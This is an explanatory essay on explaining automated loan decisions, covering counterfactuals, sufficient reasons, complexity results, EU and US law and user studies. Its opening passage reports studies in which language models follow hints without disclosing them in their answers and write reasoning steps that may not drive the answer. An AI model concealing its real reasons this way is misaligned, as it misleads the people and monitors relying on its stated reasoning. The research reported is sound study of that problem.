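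The professor's row differs most. A keyword search counts any mention of what the professor believes, even if the model then claims to have reached its answer independently. Similarly, a loan applicant could see a factor somewhere in the file without learning that it decided the case.

An applicant would probably not see the chain of thought anyway. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the chains of thought and the final answers separately for keywords, in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. The hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases and in neither place in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times and never mentioned one in its answer. Keywords are a crude measure, but paraphrasing alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

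The opposite failure is a written step that plays no part in producing the answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested for this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using puzzles in which a model follows a chain of facts about invented words and writes down each word it reaches. For every step, they changed one fact so that the step led to a different word. They recorded the model's activations as it wrote that word and patched them into the original run. If the step mattered, the final answer should change to the one the altered fact implied.

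For Qwen3-4B, a small model, it did so for 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% for a random position. Editing the written word, the usual test, gave 88.2%. In the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the patched steps mattered in 68.4% of cases when the puzzle had two steps but only 29.7% when it had six. These figures could be too optimistic for a lender, because a model may well be able to classify a loan application without intermediate steps, whereas it can hardly solve such puzzles without them.

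People don't reliably report their own reasons either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. In other experiments, outsiders who only heard about the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from common beliefs about what causes what, as an outsider would.

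In a similar comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other model. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so they found no sign of privileged access. Earlier studies disagree about this. Training made the predictions more accurate, which suggests that a model can learn to describe its own behaviour better, though perhaps only from evidence available to an outsider.

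Unlike Nisbett and Wilson, a lender can repeat the same decision with one thing changed. If the model gives the applicant's debt as its reason for refusing a loan but still refuses when the debt is much lower, that reason was at best incomplete.

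## What would have kept or changed the decision

Sufficient reasons state what was enough for a classifier's decision, and counterfactuals state what would have changed it. Both require only the ability to run the classifier on different inputs, however it works internally. Neither mentions neighbours, coefficients or units, so both can be used to compare the lender's three classifiers directly.

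### Facts that were enough

For a classifier f and a case x, a set of features is a sufficient reason if f gives the same decision for every possible case that matches x on those features. The full set of features is always sufficient, but it doesn't help the applicant understand the decision, so researchers look for smaller sets. Barceló and colleagues distinguish minimal sufficient reasons, which stop being sufficient if any one feature is dropped, from minimum sufficient reasons, which have the fewest features possible.

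Their example has three yes-or-no features, which could record whether a customer has a job, a guarantor and a bank account. The data contain one past loan for each of the eight combinations. Customers with a bank account and at least one of the other two repaid, and the other five defaulted. A new applicant has none of the three, and the classifier with k = 1 refuses the loan. Having no bank account is a sufficient reason for the refusal. Having neither a job nor a guarantor is also sufficient, though lacking one of them is not enough by itself. Both reasons are minimal, but only the first is minimum, because it involves one feature instead of two.

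A program can find a minimal reason by starting with all the features and dropping them one by one, as long as the rest remain sufficient. The reason it finds depends on the order in which it drops them. If the program drops the bank account first, it ends with the job and the guarantor. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) calls such reasons "prime implicants", a term from logic, and points out that one decision can have several of different lengths. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) adds that the full set of prime implicants can be quite large. A lender that gives one of them has usually chosen it from several.

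Sufficient reasons don't help the original loan applicant, because the only one is the pair of figures they already know. Whichever classifier the lender uses, a high enough income would outweigh the debt of 0.4, and a low enough debt would make up for the income of -0.2. A looser test is to fix one figure, vary the other, and count how often the decision stays the same. If we fix the debt at 0.4 and take the income from each of the eight old loans in turn, the logistic model refuses five times and the network six. If we fix the income and vary the debt, both refuse five times. By this measure, the network's decision depends more on this applicant's debt than on their income.

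Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, note that a set of features is sufficient exactly when no change to the remaining features could alter the decision. A change that reverses the decision must therefore involve at least one feature from every sufficient set. For example, the applicant with no job, guarantor or bank account needs a bank account and either a job or a guarantor.

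### The nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people affected. Their example is a customer who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and they argued that none of this requires describing the model's internal logic. (The EU's Court of Justice later accepted, in the Austrian credit case, that information of this kind may be enough.)

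Many changes would reverse a decision, so they look for a small one. Their method searches for the case x' with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x') - target)² + distance between x and x'

and raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Suppose the lender applies this to its logistic model, with a target of zero log-odds and the squared straight-line distance. At λ = 1 the search returns an income of 0.05 and a debt of 0.15, which the model would still refuse, with log-odds of -0.16. At λ = 10 the log-odds are -0.02. As λ grows, the result approaches (0.1, 0.1).

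A linear model needs no search, because the nearest point on its boundary has a formula. With w for the list of coefficients and |w|² for the sum of their squares,

x' = x - (f(x) / |w|²) × w

Here f(x) is -0.9 and |w|² is 4.5, so the applicant's figures move by 0.2 × (1.5, -1.5). Income rises by 0.3 and debt falls by 0.3, which again gives (0.1, 0.1), at a distance of 0.424 from the original point.

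The answer depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an absurd 8.4. So they recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (its typical distance from the median). The smallest change by this measure tends to involve few features, and the same student then needed only a better exam score. The measure doesn't single out one change for the lender's file, because both features have a median absolute deviation of 0.75. Under the logistic model, a rise of 0.6 in income, a cut of 0.6 in debt and every mixture of the two are therefore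 equally near.

### One counterfactual, three mechanisms

By straight-line distance, the nearest approval is (0.1, 0.1) for all three classifiers. The network refuses everyone the logistic model refuses, and some others, but it approves this point. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the point is as far from R2 as from D2, and as far from R1 as from D3. The third vote is therefore a tie, which goes to repayment.

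| Change | Logistic regression | Three neighbours | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, by the shortest route | Income 0.1, debt 0.1 | Income 0.1, debt 0.1 | Income 0.1, debt 0.1 |
| Income only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Debt only | -0.2 | -0.2 | -0.2 |

One could conclude that the counterfactual is the explanation that matters. An applicant who plans to raise their income by 0.3 and cut their debt by 0.3 can ignore whether the lender counts votes or adds up units. Wachter and colleagues defend counterfactuals on similar grounds, as a way to help people act rather than merely understand.

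White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) disagree in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*. They follow Woodward in requiring an explanation to include a generalisation that relates inputs to outputs, and a single boundary point does not provide one. In their example, Mr Jones earns $32,000 and would have got a loan if he had earned $35,000. He still does not know what each feature contributed to his score, or whether, say, his years in employment count only at salaries below $34,000.

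The second row of the table supports them. An applicant who knew only the shared counterfactual might reason that, since the two changes add up to 0.6, raising income alone by 0.6 would also work. It would for two of the classifiers, but not for the network, which still applies its surcharge at a debt of 0.4. The counterfactual also omits grounds for complaint that don't concern the applicant's own figures. If the lender had wrongly recorded both D2 and D3 as defaults, correcting the file would get the applicant the loan under the nearest-neighbour classifier, with no change in income or debt. The shared counterfactual is therefore enough for an applicant who follows its plan exactly, but one who changes the plan or doubts the evidence also needs to know how the classifier reaches its decision.

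White and d'Avila Garcez's own method, CLEAR, combines the two. It fits a regression to the area between the case and the boundary, then compares the changes that the regression predicts will reverse the decision with those that actually do. The same test would show that the network's gradient at the applicant's figures gives the wrong estimate, since it predicts that cutting debt by 0.225 is enough when the cut needed is 0.6. In five case studies, CLEAR's regressions were on average over 40% more faithful than LIME's by this measure.

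### What an answer costs to compute

Anyone can find these answers on graph paper when there are two features, but with hundreds, the difficulty depends greatly on the type of classifier. The table gives the worst-case difficulty of three tasks, combining results from Barceló and colleagues with those in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*.

| Classifier | Smallest change that reverses the decision | Checking a sufficient reason | Finding a minimum sufficient reason |
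|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, yes-or-no features | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Nearest neighbours, straight-line distance, fixed k | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbours, sum of absolute differences, k of 3 or more | NP-complete | coNP-complete | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, yes-or-no features, k of 3 or more | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Network, yes-or-no features | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

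"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The other labels describe problems that have no fast method unless P = NP. For an NP-complete problem, it is at least easy to check a proposed answer. For a coNP-complete one, a single counterexample refutes a false claim, but confirming a true one is hard. Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. (Strictly, these labels apply to yes-or-no versions of the tasks, such as whether a change of a given size would be enough.)

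The last two rows are identical. When the features are yes-or-no questions and distance is the number of answers on which two cases differ (the Hamming distance), a vote among three neighbours is as hard to explain in these ways as the output of a deep network.

Straight-line distance is easier because the points equally far from two stored cases form a straight line, or a flat surface when there are more features. The classifier therefore approves applicants within a set of flat-sided regions, and standard methods can find the nearest point in each. The number of regions grows quickly with k, so the result holds only for a fixed k. If distance is the sum of absolute differences, the dividing lines bend, and the problem is NP-complete even with k = 1 and a file of two loans, one repaid and one in default. Barceló and colleagues prove this by turning a packing problem into a loan file. Each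 feature is an item whose weight is the size of the change it needs and whose value is how much closer that change brings the applicant to the repaid loan. Finding a small enough change is then equivalent to packing enough value under a weight limit.

This adds to the case against calling nearest-neighbour classifiers self-explanatory. Anyone who asks which of an applicant's features mattered, or what to change, needs a separate and possibly slow calculation. In one of Barceló and colleagues' examples, a classifier with k = 1 correctly labels an image of a handwritten 4. The nearest stored image is another 4, which does little to show why the answer was not 9. The counterfactual shows why by changing 13 of the 784 pixels, which turns the classification into a 9. Those pixels mark key differences between the shapes of the two digits.

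Problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice. With general-purpose solvers on a laptop, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases in under two minutes, though only for k = 1. Accepting approximate answers helps less than one might expect. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied sets of features that fix the output only with a chosen probability. For logic circuits, a special case of networks, finding a small set of this kind is also intractable, and so is finding one reasonably close in size to the smallest.

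For linear models, ranking the features by their effect on the score gives both the minimum sufficient reason and the smallest change. But a sufficient reason may be too long to read, even when it is easy to compute. In the earlier credit model with 10,000 features, 5,100 count against the applicant, and reversing 100 of those would get the applicant the loan. A minimum sufficient reason contains 5,001 features, and any 5,001 of the 5,100 would be sufficient.

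The ranking of models also depends on the question asked. Bassan and colleagues show that for linear models, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is harder for every possible applicant than for a single one. For networks and decision trees, finding the smallest sufficient set is easier for all applicants at once than for one. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* accordingly presents its measure as one formal notion of interpretability among others.

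### When the advice fails

A counterfactual is a true statement about the model, but applicants will read it as advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists the conditions that must be met for the advice to be good.

A decision can have many counterfactuals. A lender that sends only one decides for the applicant which change is best, and could choose whichever suits its own business. Wachter and colleagues suggest sending several, covering different kinds of change. Barocas and colleagues reply that this eventually reveals the model, which companies will resist. The logistic lender would reveal its model after sending just two, such as "an income of 0.4 with your present debt" and "a debt of -0.2 with your present income", because two points determine the straight line that is its entire approval rule.

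Some counterfactuals involve changes a person can't make. For two Black students in the law school data, the nearest counterfactual included being white. A lender could tell its program never to suggest changes to race or age, which is sensible for someone who wants a loan next year but removes the most important finding for someone who wants to contest the decision, so the two purposes need different lists of allowed changes. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. With images, the search can produce inputs that are impossible in a subtler way. The same technique produces "adversarial" pictures, which look unchanged to people but get a different label, so Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals for images needed more research. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes that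 results are often implausible unless the search is restricted to likely cases, and that nobody usually knows exactly which cases are likely.

Changing one feature can also change another. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. Someone who changes jobs for better pay resets their length of employment to zero and may be refused despite reaching the suggested income. Someone who waits for a pay rise gains on both features and needs less income than the letter said. In the invented case, suppose the applicant retrains for a better job and borrows 0.5 for every 1 that their income rises. The logistic model would approve them once income and debt both reached 1, and so would the three-nearest-neighbour classifier. The network has the same nearest counterfactual but would never approve them, because it requires three more units of income for each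 extra unit of debt.

Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* that no method can name, for every decision, changes that would secure the loan whatever happens to the other features. They distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation and find that nearly all existing methods produce the same type. Wachter and colleagues knew they were ignoring how features affect one another. They argue that a causal model of applicants' lives would be very hard to build and explain, and that one important use of counterfactuals, checking for mistakes, does not need one. An applicant looking for an error, such as a debt entered with the wrong sign, can reasonably treat each figure separately.

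Finally, the model may change before the applicant returns. Suppose the applicant cuts their debt to -0.2, as required under the logistic model. If the lender has meanwhile retrained that model with either of the two penalties tried earlier, the new log-odds are -0.14 or -0.24 and the lender refuses again, because both versions weigh debt less heavily than income. A nearest-neighbour classifier changes whenever the lender adds a loan to the file, and one new default close to (0.1, 0.1) would turn that approval into a refusal. Advising a larger change than necessary gives some protection, but a larger change is harder for the applicant to make. The lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. It would then bear the risk of retraining, which is under its control.

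## Who the explanation is for

A promise to honour old advice would help an applicant who plans to reapply, but not one who thinks the refusal was a mistake. It would also be no use to the loan officer, the lender's engineers or a regulator. All of these people may ask why the lender refused the loan, but they want the answer for different purposes.

### Different uses for an answer

An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs the figures that the lender used and enough of the rule to see how they affected the decision. Suppose again that a clerk typed a debt of 0.4 instead of -0.4, and that the lender uses the logistic model. If the letter reads "You would have got the loan with a debt of -0.2", the applicant will notice the error at once, because they already owe less than that. "You would have got the loan with an income of 0.4" is equally true of the model but gives no hint of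 the error. Feature scores of -0.3 for income and -0.6 for debt would at least draw attention to the debt figure, though a copy of the form would be better than any of these.

An applicant who accepts the refusal and wants a better result next time needs counterfactuals, preferably several. They would not learn what to change from D2's file, and feature scores can lead them to change something in the wrong direction.

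A loan officer has to decide whether to follow the model's output. Suppose the network refuses a new applicant with R3's figures. With the average customer as the baseline, integrated gradients give +2.25 for income and -3.6 for debt. These scores are faithful to the network, but they give the officer no reason to doubt it. R3's file does, because R3 is the only past borrower with those exact figures and repaid the loan. The officer needs evidence about whether the model is right in this case. Past cases, shown with their outcomes and their distances from the applicant, come closest to providing it, as long as the distances use features the officer understands.

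A clinician faces the same decision but can also examine the patient, which makes feature scores more useful. If the output depended mainly on a blood pressure reading and the clinician knows the cuff was faulty, they can take the reading again.

The best explanation for the applicant may be one of the worst for a developer looking for faults. "Your debt exceeds your income" fully explains the original refusal, but it omits the network's fault, a surcharge on debt above 0.3. The developer can find the surcharge by starting with the 13 numbers that did not answer the applicant's question. The file then shows that only three of the eight borrowers had a debt above 0.3, and one of them repaid. Without the surcharge, the network would classify all eight loans correctly. Nobody could find such a fault in a large network by reading the weights, so developers turn to influential training examples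 or to feature scores for many cases.

An auditor or regulator who checks whether the lender obeys the law usually has to look at many decisions, because one applicant's letter cannot show whether the lender refuses one group more often than another. The auditor needs the lender's records and, ideally, should be able to run the model on invented applicants.

That access also lets an auditor check the letters themselves. If the lender used the network but told customers it used the logistic formula, the original applicant could not detect this, because both give that applicant the same score. An auditor who also tried R3's figures would find that the two scores differ.

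### Explanations that suit the lender

The lender writes the letter and has its own interests, such as avoiding complaints, which it can serve without writing anything false. Since the main reason depends on the comparison, a lender that knew its debt records were unreliable could compare this applicant with R1, which would direct attention to income. It could also run several explanation methods on each refusal and send whichever result sounded most convincing. The letters might all be accurate in some sense, but the lender would have chosen them for their effect on the reader.

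One safeguard is for the lender to commit to a method and a comparison before any applications arrive, and to name both in every letter. It then couldn't tailor its reasons to each applicant. It could still pick the method that suited it best overall, so an auditor would want to know which other methods it had tried.

Lenders also have a legitimate interest in keeping some things from competitors. EU law defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Lenders are known to look at income and debt, but the exact weights might qualify. An applicant would need those same weights to check the lender's arithmetic.

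### A contract for €10 a month

This conflict was central to the Austrian credit case. The phone operator had refused the customer, whom the Court of Justice of the EU calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, although the score Dun & Bradstreet gave her was high. The company told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". On Hempel and Oppenheim's account, that statement could not explain the refusal, because the refusal did not follow from it.

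Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, citing a trade secret, and lost in October 2019, but gave CK nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment, the city declined on the ground that the company had already done enough. She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what a proper answer would contain. The expert listed:

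- the personal data that went into the factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

This amounts to a scorecard with CK's own bands marked. To check it, she would also need the comparable results the expert requested, from the six months before and after hers, because one person's figures may not be enough to show that a formula is false.

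The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, required. Lawyers had argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, since the word appears in its preamble but not in the article on automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court held that the right exists and covers both how the mechanism works and the result. The judges reasoned mainly from the law's purpose. The GDPR lets people contest decisions made solely by automated means, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons.

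The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the judges compared the word for "meaningful" across language versions. The Dutch word suggests that the information should be useful, the Romanian word that it should be relevant, and the English and German words that it should be intelligible and have some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

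A company must therefore explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, so the invented lender could not satisfy the applicant's request with a printout of its network or a trace of their figures through the three units. The Court also ruled out complexity as an excuse, so the lender could not claim that the network was too complicated to explain.

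The judges added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but a single counterfactual does not fit well with the duty to explain the procedure actually applied. The lender's three classifiers share the same nearest approval, so that point does not describe the procedure of any of them. Several variations describe the procedures better, since raising income alone distinguishes the network from the other two. The Court's phrase, "the extent to which a variation" in the data would have mattered, arguably requires more than one point.

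The wording also covers all the personal data that the company took into account. A list of only the features that CK could change would leave out her age and sex, so it would probably not satisfy the ruling.

The Court dealt separately with the contradiction between CK's high score and the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her the profile that the operator relied on, she could obtain it through her right of access to her own data. If the profile and the score she received really differed, the company had to explain the difference. The right of access also lets people check whether their personal data are correct, so the applicant with the mistyped debt would use that right and would not need an explanation of the model.

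Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that no country may decide this in advance. The supervisory authority or a court must decide case by case on access to claimed trade secrets, as with other people's data. The ruling thus requires a faithful explanation but does not guarantee that the customer can check that it is faithful. In lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, by contrast, EU rules ensure that at least one person from each side can see restricted documents.

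None of this settled CK's own dispute, which the national court has to decide following the ruling, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). By the time of the ruling, more than five years had passed since CK won her first judgment.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR provisions behind the ruling may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), a paper by the digital rights network EDRi, companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests for personal data if they considered them abusive or excessive, or if the requests were not made exclusively for data protection purposes. A company might try to use the last ground against someone like CK, who also wanted a phone contract. EDRi also warned that a proposed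 change to Article 22, which restricts automated decisions, could make such decisions the default in areas such as credit.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states dropped the second change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a position on the package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that talks on a final text can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in Parliament's work caused by divisions in the largest political group. So the GDPR provisions that the Court interpreted in CK's case still apply unamended.

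### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, so a lender may try to avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person makes the final decision.

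Four conditions limit the right:

- The system must be among the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. Systems for critical infrastructure are excluded.
- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law may already provide the same right.

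Anyone who meets these conditions can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A loan applicant would ask the lender, even if another company built the model. The request also covers how the loan officer used the model's output, which none of the methods for explaining models can show. If the officer approves nine in ten of the applicants the network rejects, an explanation of the network's output gives only a small part of why this applicant was refused.

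It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Shortly before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. For the uses in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation changes neither its text nor its date. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations not specifically addressed keep their original dates. On a literal reading, Article 86 therefore already applies.

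However, the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the first section of Chapter III, which does not yet apply. One could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, so a lender can already see that a credit model is on the list and doesn't need to wait for the classification rule.

The transitional rules weaken this reply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date, December 2027, only if those systems later undergo significant changes in design. "Operators" includes organisations that use a system, such as the lender, and every credit model in use today predates that deadline. The stronger reading of the text seems to be that this exemption covers Article 86, although the preamble explains the exemption mainly by the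 burdens on companies that supply the systems, which is a weaker reason for denying someone an explanation. If Article 86 is covered, an applicant refused this year cannot rely on it, and neither could one refused in 2028 by the same unaltered model. Until a court decides, applicants have a stronger claim under the GDPR or national law, such as the new French right.

### Specific reasons in the United States

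In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or to tell the applicant that they can request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score. "Your score was below our cut-off" is therefore insufficient under Regulation B, even though it passed van Fraassen's test of favouring the refusal over its alternatives.

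The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, even if their connection with repayment is unclear, as in the commentary's example of the age of a car. The lender would therefore have to list a suppressor variable such as the time since payday if it was a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short".

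For credit scores, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the cut-off. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results to either.

The two methods can disagree about the invented loan. Suppose the average applicant has an income and a debt of zero, and those who barely pass average 0.5 on both. Under the logistic model, the applicant's shortfalls in log-odds are:

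| Comparison | Income | Debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 | 0.60 | Debt |
| Applicants who barely passed | 1.05 | -0.15 | Income |

In the second row, debt is not a reason, since the applicant owes less than the people who barely passed. The lender could lawfully send a letter that says only "debt" or only "income", without naming the comparison. Neither letter would tell an applicant much about what to change. Both methods are fixed in advance, though, which limits how far a lender can tailor its reasons to a particular person.

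The commentary's methods rely on each factor having its own points, as it does in scorecards and logistic regression. A lender with a network has to calculate feature scores first, so it must choose a method for doing that as well as a comparison. Nearest-neighbour decisions are even harder to explain, because "three similar customers defaulted" doesn't identify a factor. If the lender looks for one by replacing the applicant's income with the average, the vote to refuse goes from 3–0 to 2–1. Replacing the debt instead has the same effect, so neither factor stands out as the principal reason.

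In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues Regulation B, made large changes to the regulation but did not change this duty. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, lists the notices among the parts that the new rule left untouched. The CFPB had also issued guidance in 2022 that a lender cannot use the complexity of its model to excuse vague reasons. Withdrawing such guidance would not remove the duty, because the Act itself requires specific reasons.

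The April rule matters more to auditors. Regulation B had recognised an "effects test", under which a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the harm was unintentional. An auditor could therefore begin by counting refusals. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice could not meet as well. Under the new rule, which took effect on 21 July, the CFPB's position is that the Act does not cover such effects. On this reading, neutral criteria break the law only if they serve as proxies for characteristics such as race or sex and the lender designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people.

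Coefficients, neighbours and counterfactuals cannot reveal a lender's intention. They may show that a postcode counts heavily in a model, but not why the lender included it. For that, an auditor would need internal messages, design documents and records of the alternatives the lender rejected. Counting refusals still matters for mortgages, where the Fair Housing Act allows claims about effects, and under some state laws. It could matter again under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if the National Fair Housing Alliance wins its lawsuit to overturn the rule.

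The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, expects explainability to remain important to lenders, partly because it can help them avoid using proxies. But it expects some lenders outside the mortgage business to test less for unequal effects, to avoid creating internal analyses that someone could use against them in court.

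## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot properly contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Experiments are needed to test whether an explanation gives them that understanding. Most experiments put volunteers in the loan officer's position rather than the applicant's. The volunteers see a model's output, with or without an explanation, and have to do something with it.

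Researchers then measure quite different things. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 articles on user studies and sorted the measures into groups. Five matter most here:

- **Prediction:** whether people can say what the model will output for a new case.
- **Error detection:** whether they notice wrong outputs and reject them.
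- **Joint decisions:** how often the person who has the model's help ends up with the right answer.
- **Trust:** how much confidence people say they have in the model.
- **Satisfaction:** whether they like the explanation or find it clear.

An explanation can help people predict a model's outputs without helping them spot the wrong ones. A loan officer who knows a logistic regression's formula can predict every output exactly, but the formula doesn't show whether a particular applicant will repay. To spot a wrong output, the officer needs information that the model lacks.

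Joint decisions can even improve while error detection gets worse. Suppose an officer reviews 100 applications, the network is right about 80 of them, and an explanation makes the officer 10 percentage points more likely to agree with any output, right or wrong:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that the officer follows | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs that the officer rejects | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
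| Correct decisions | 72 | 78 |

The officer makes six more correct decisions but catches fewer of the network's errors. If the network were right about only 40 of the 100, the same explanation would reduce correct decisions from 56 to 54. In general, when agreement with a yes-or-no output rises by d for right and wrong outputs alike, the person's accuracy changes by d × (2p - 1), where p is the share of outputs that are right. Researchers usually choose p when they select the test cases, so they can partly determine whether an explanation appears to help.

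### Coefficients and the flat with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of showing people a model's coefficients. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with help from a linear model, which used either two features or eight. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and essentially the same predictions. Some participants also saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw the model as a black box.

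People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its output. In the first experiment they also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with an eight-feature black box did, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. However, they followed its predictions no more closely than that group followed theirs. Following the model more closely would have made their estimates for ordinary flats more accurate, because it was better at the task than they were.

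The researchers then added a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overprices such a flat because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Participants who saw the coefficients could see the cause of the error, yet they stayed closer to the bad prediction than those with a black box. The same thing happened when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to typical American levels.

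Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In their last experiment, they told some participants that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared for these participants but remained for the others.

These coefficients were completely faithful, so faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful for catching errors. The coefficients did help the researchers, who designed the misleading flats by reading the model and noticing how much it added to the price for a bathroom. Someone with time to study a model and look for its faults can use coefficients to find them, but someone pricing a dozen flats apparently can't.

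### Heatmaps

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict a network's output, rather than make decisions with it. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar images and the network's results on them, and half also saw heatmaps of those 12 images.

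Participants who saw heatmaps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. Guessing would have given 50%, so the network remained largely unpredictable. Across both groups, 79.4% of predictions were correct when the network was right, but accuracy fell below chance when it reported an animal that wasn't there (46.9%) or missed one that was (36.7%). Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in 42.9%.

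The heatmaps did change which features participants thought the network used. Parts of the animal, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of these features for participants with heatmaps and 54.6% for those without. Heatmaps can't highlight properties of a whole image, such as lighting or contrast, so they may have drawn attention away from such causes.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found benefits in some, no effect in many, and harm in others. The results depended partly on the task. When people had to judge the model, for instance by predicting its output, heatmaps helped mostly on cases the model got wrong, but when they had to classify the image themselves, heatmaps helped mostly on cases it got right. Heatmaps could produce the second result by making people agree with the model more often, without improving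 their judgement.

The choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect on people's performance. Müller also reports that automatic scores, including those meant to measure faithfulness, typically fail to predict how well people do with a heatmap. Researchers therefore can't rely on these scores to choose a method and still need to test it with people.

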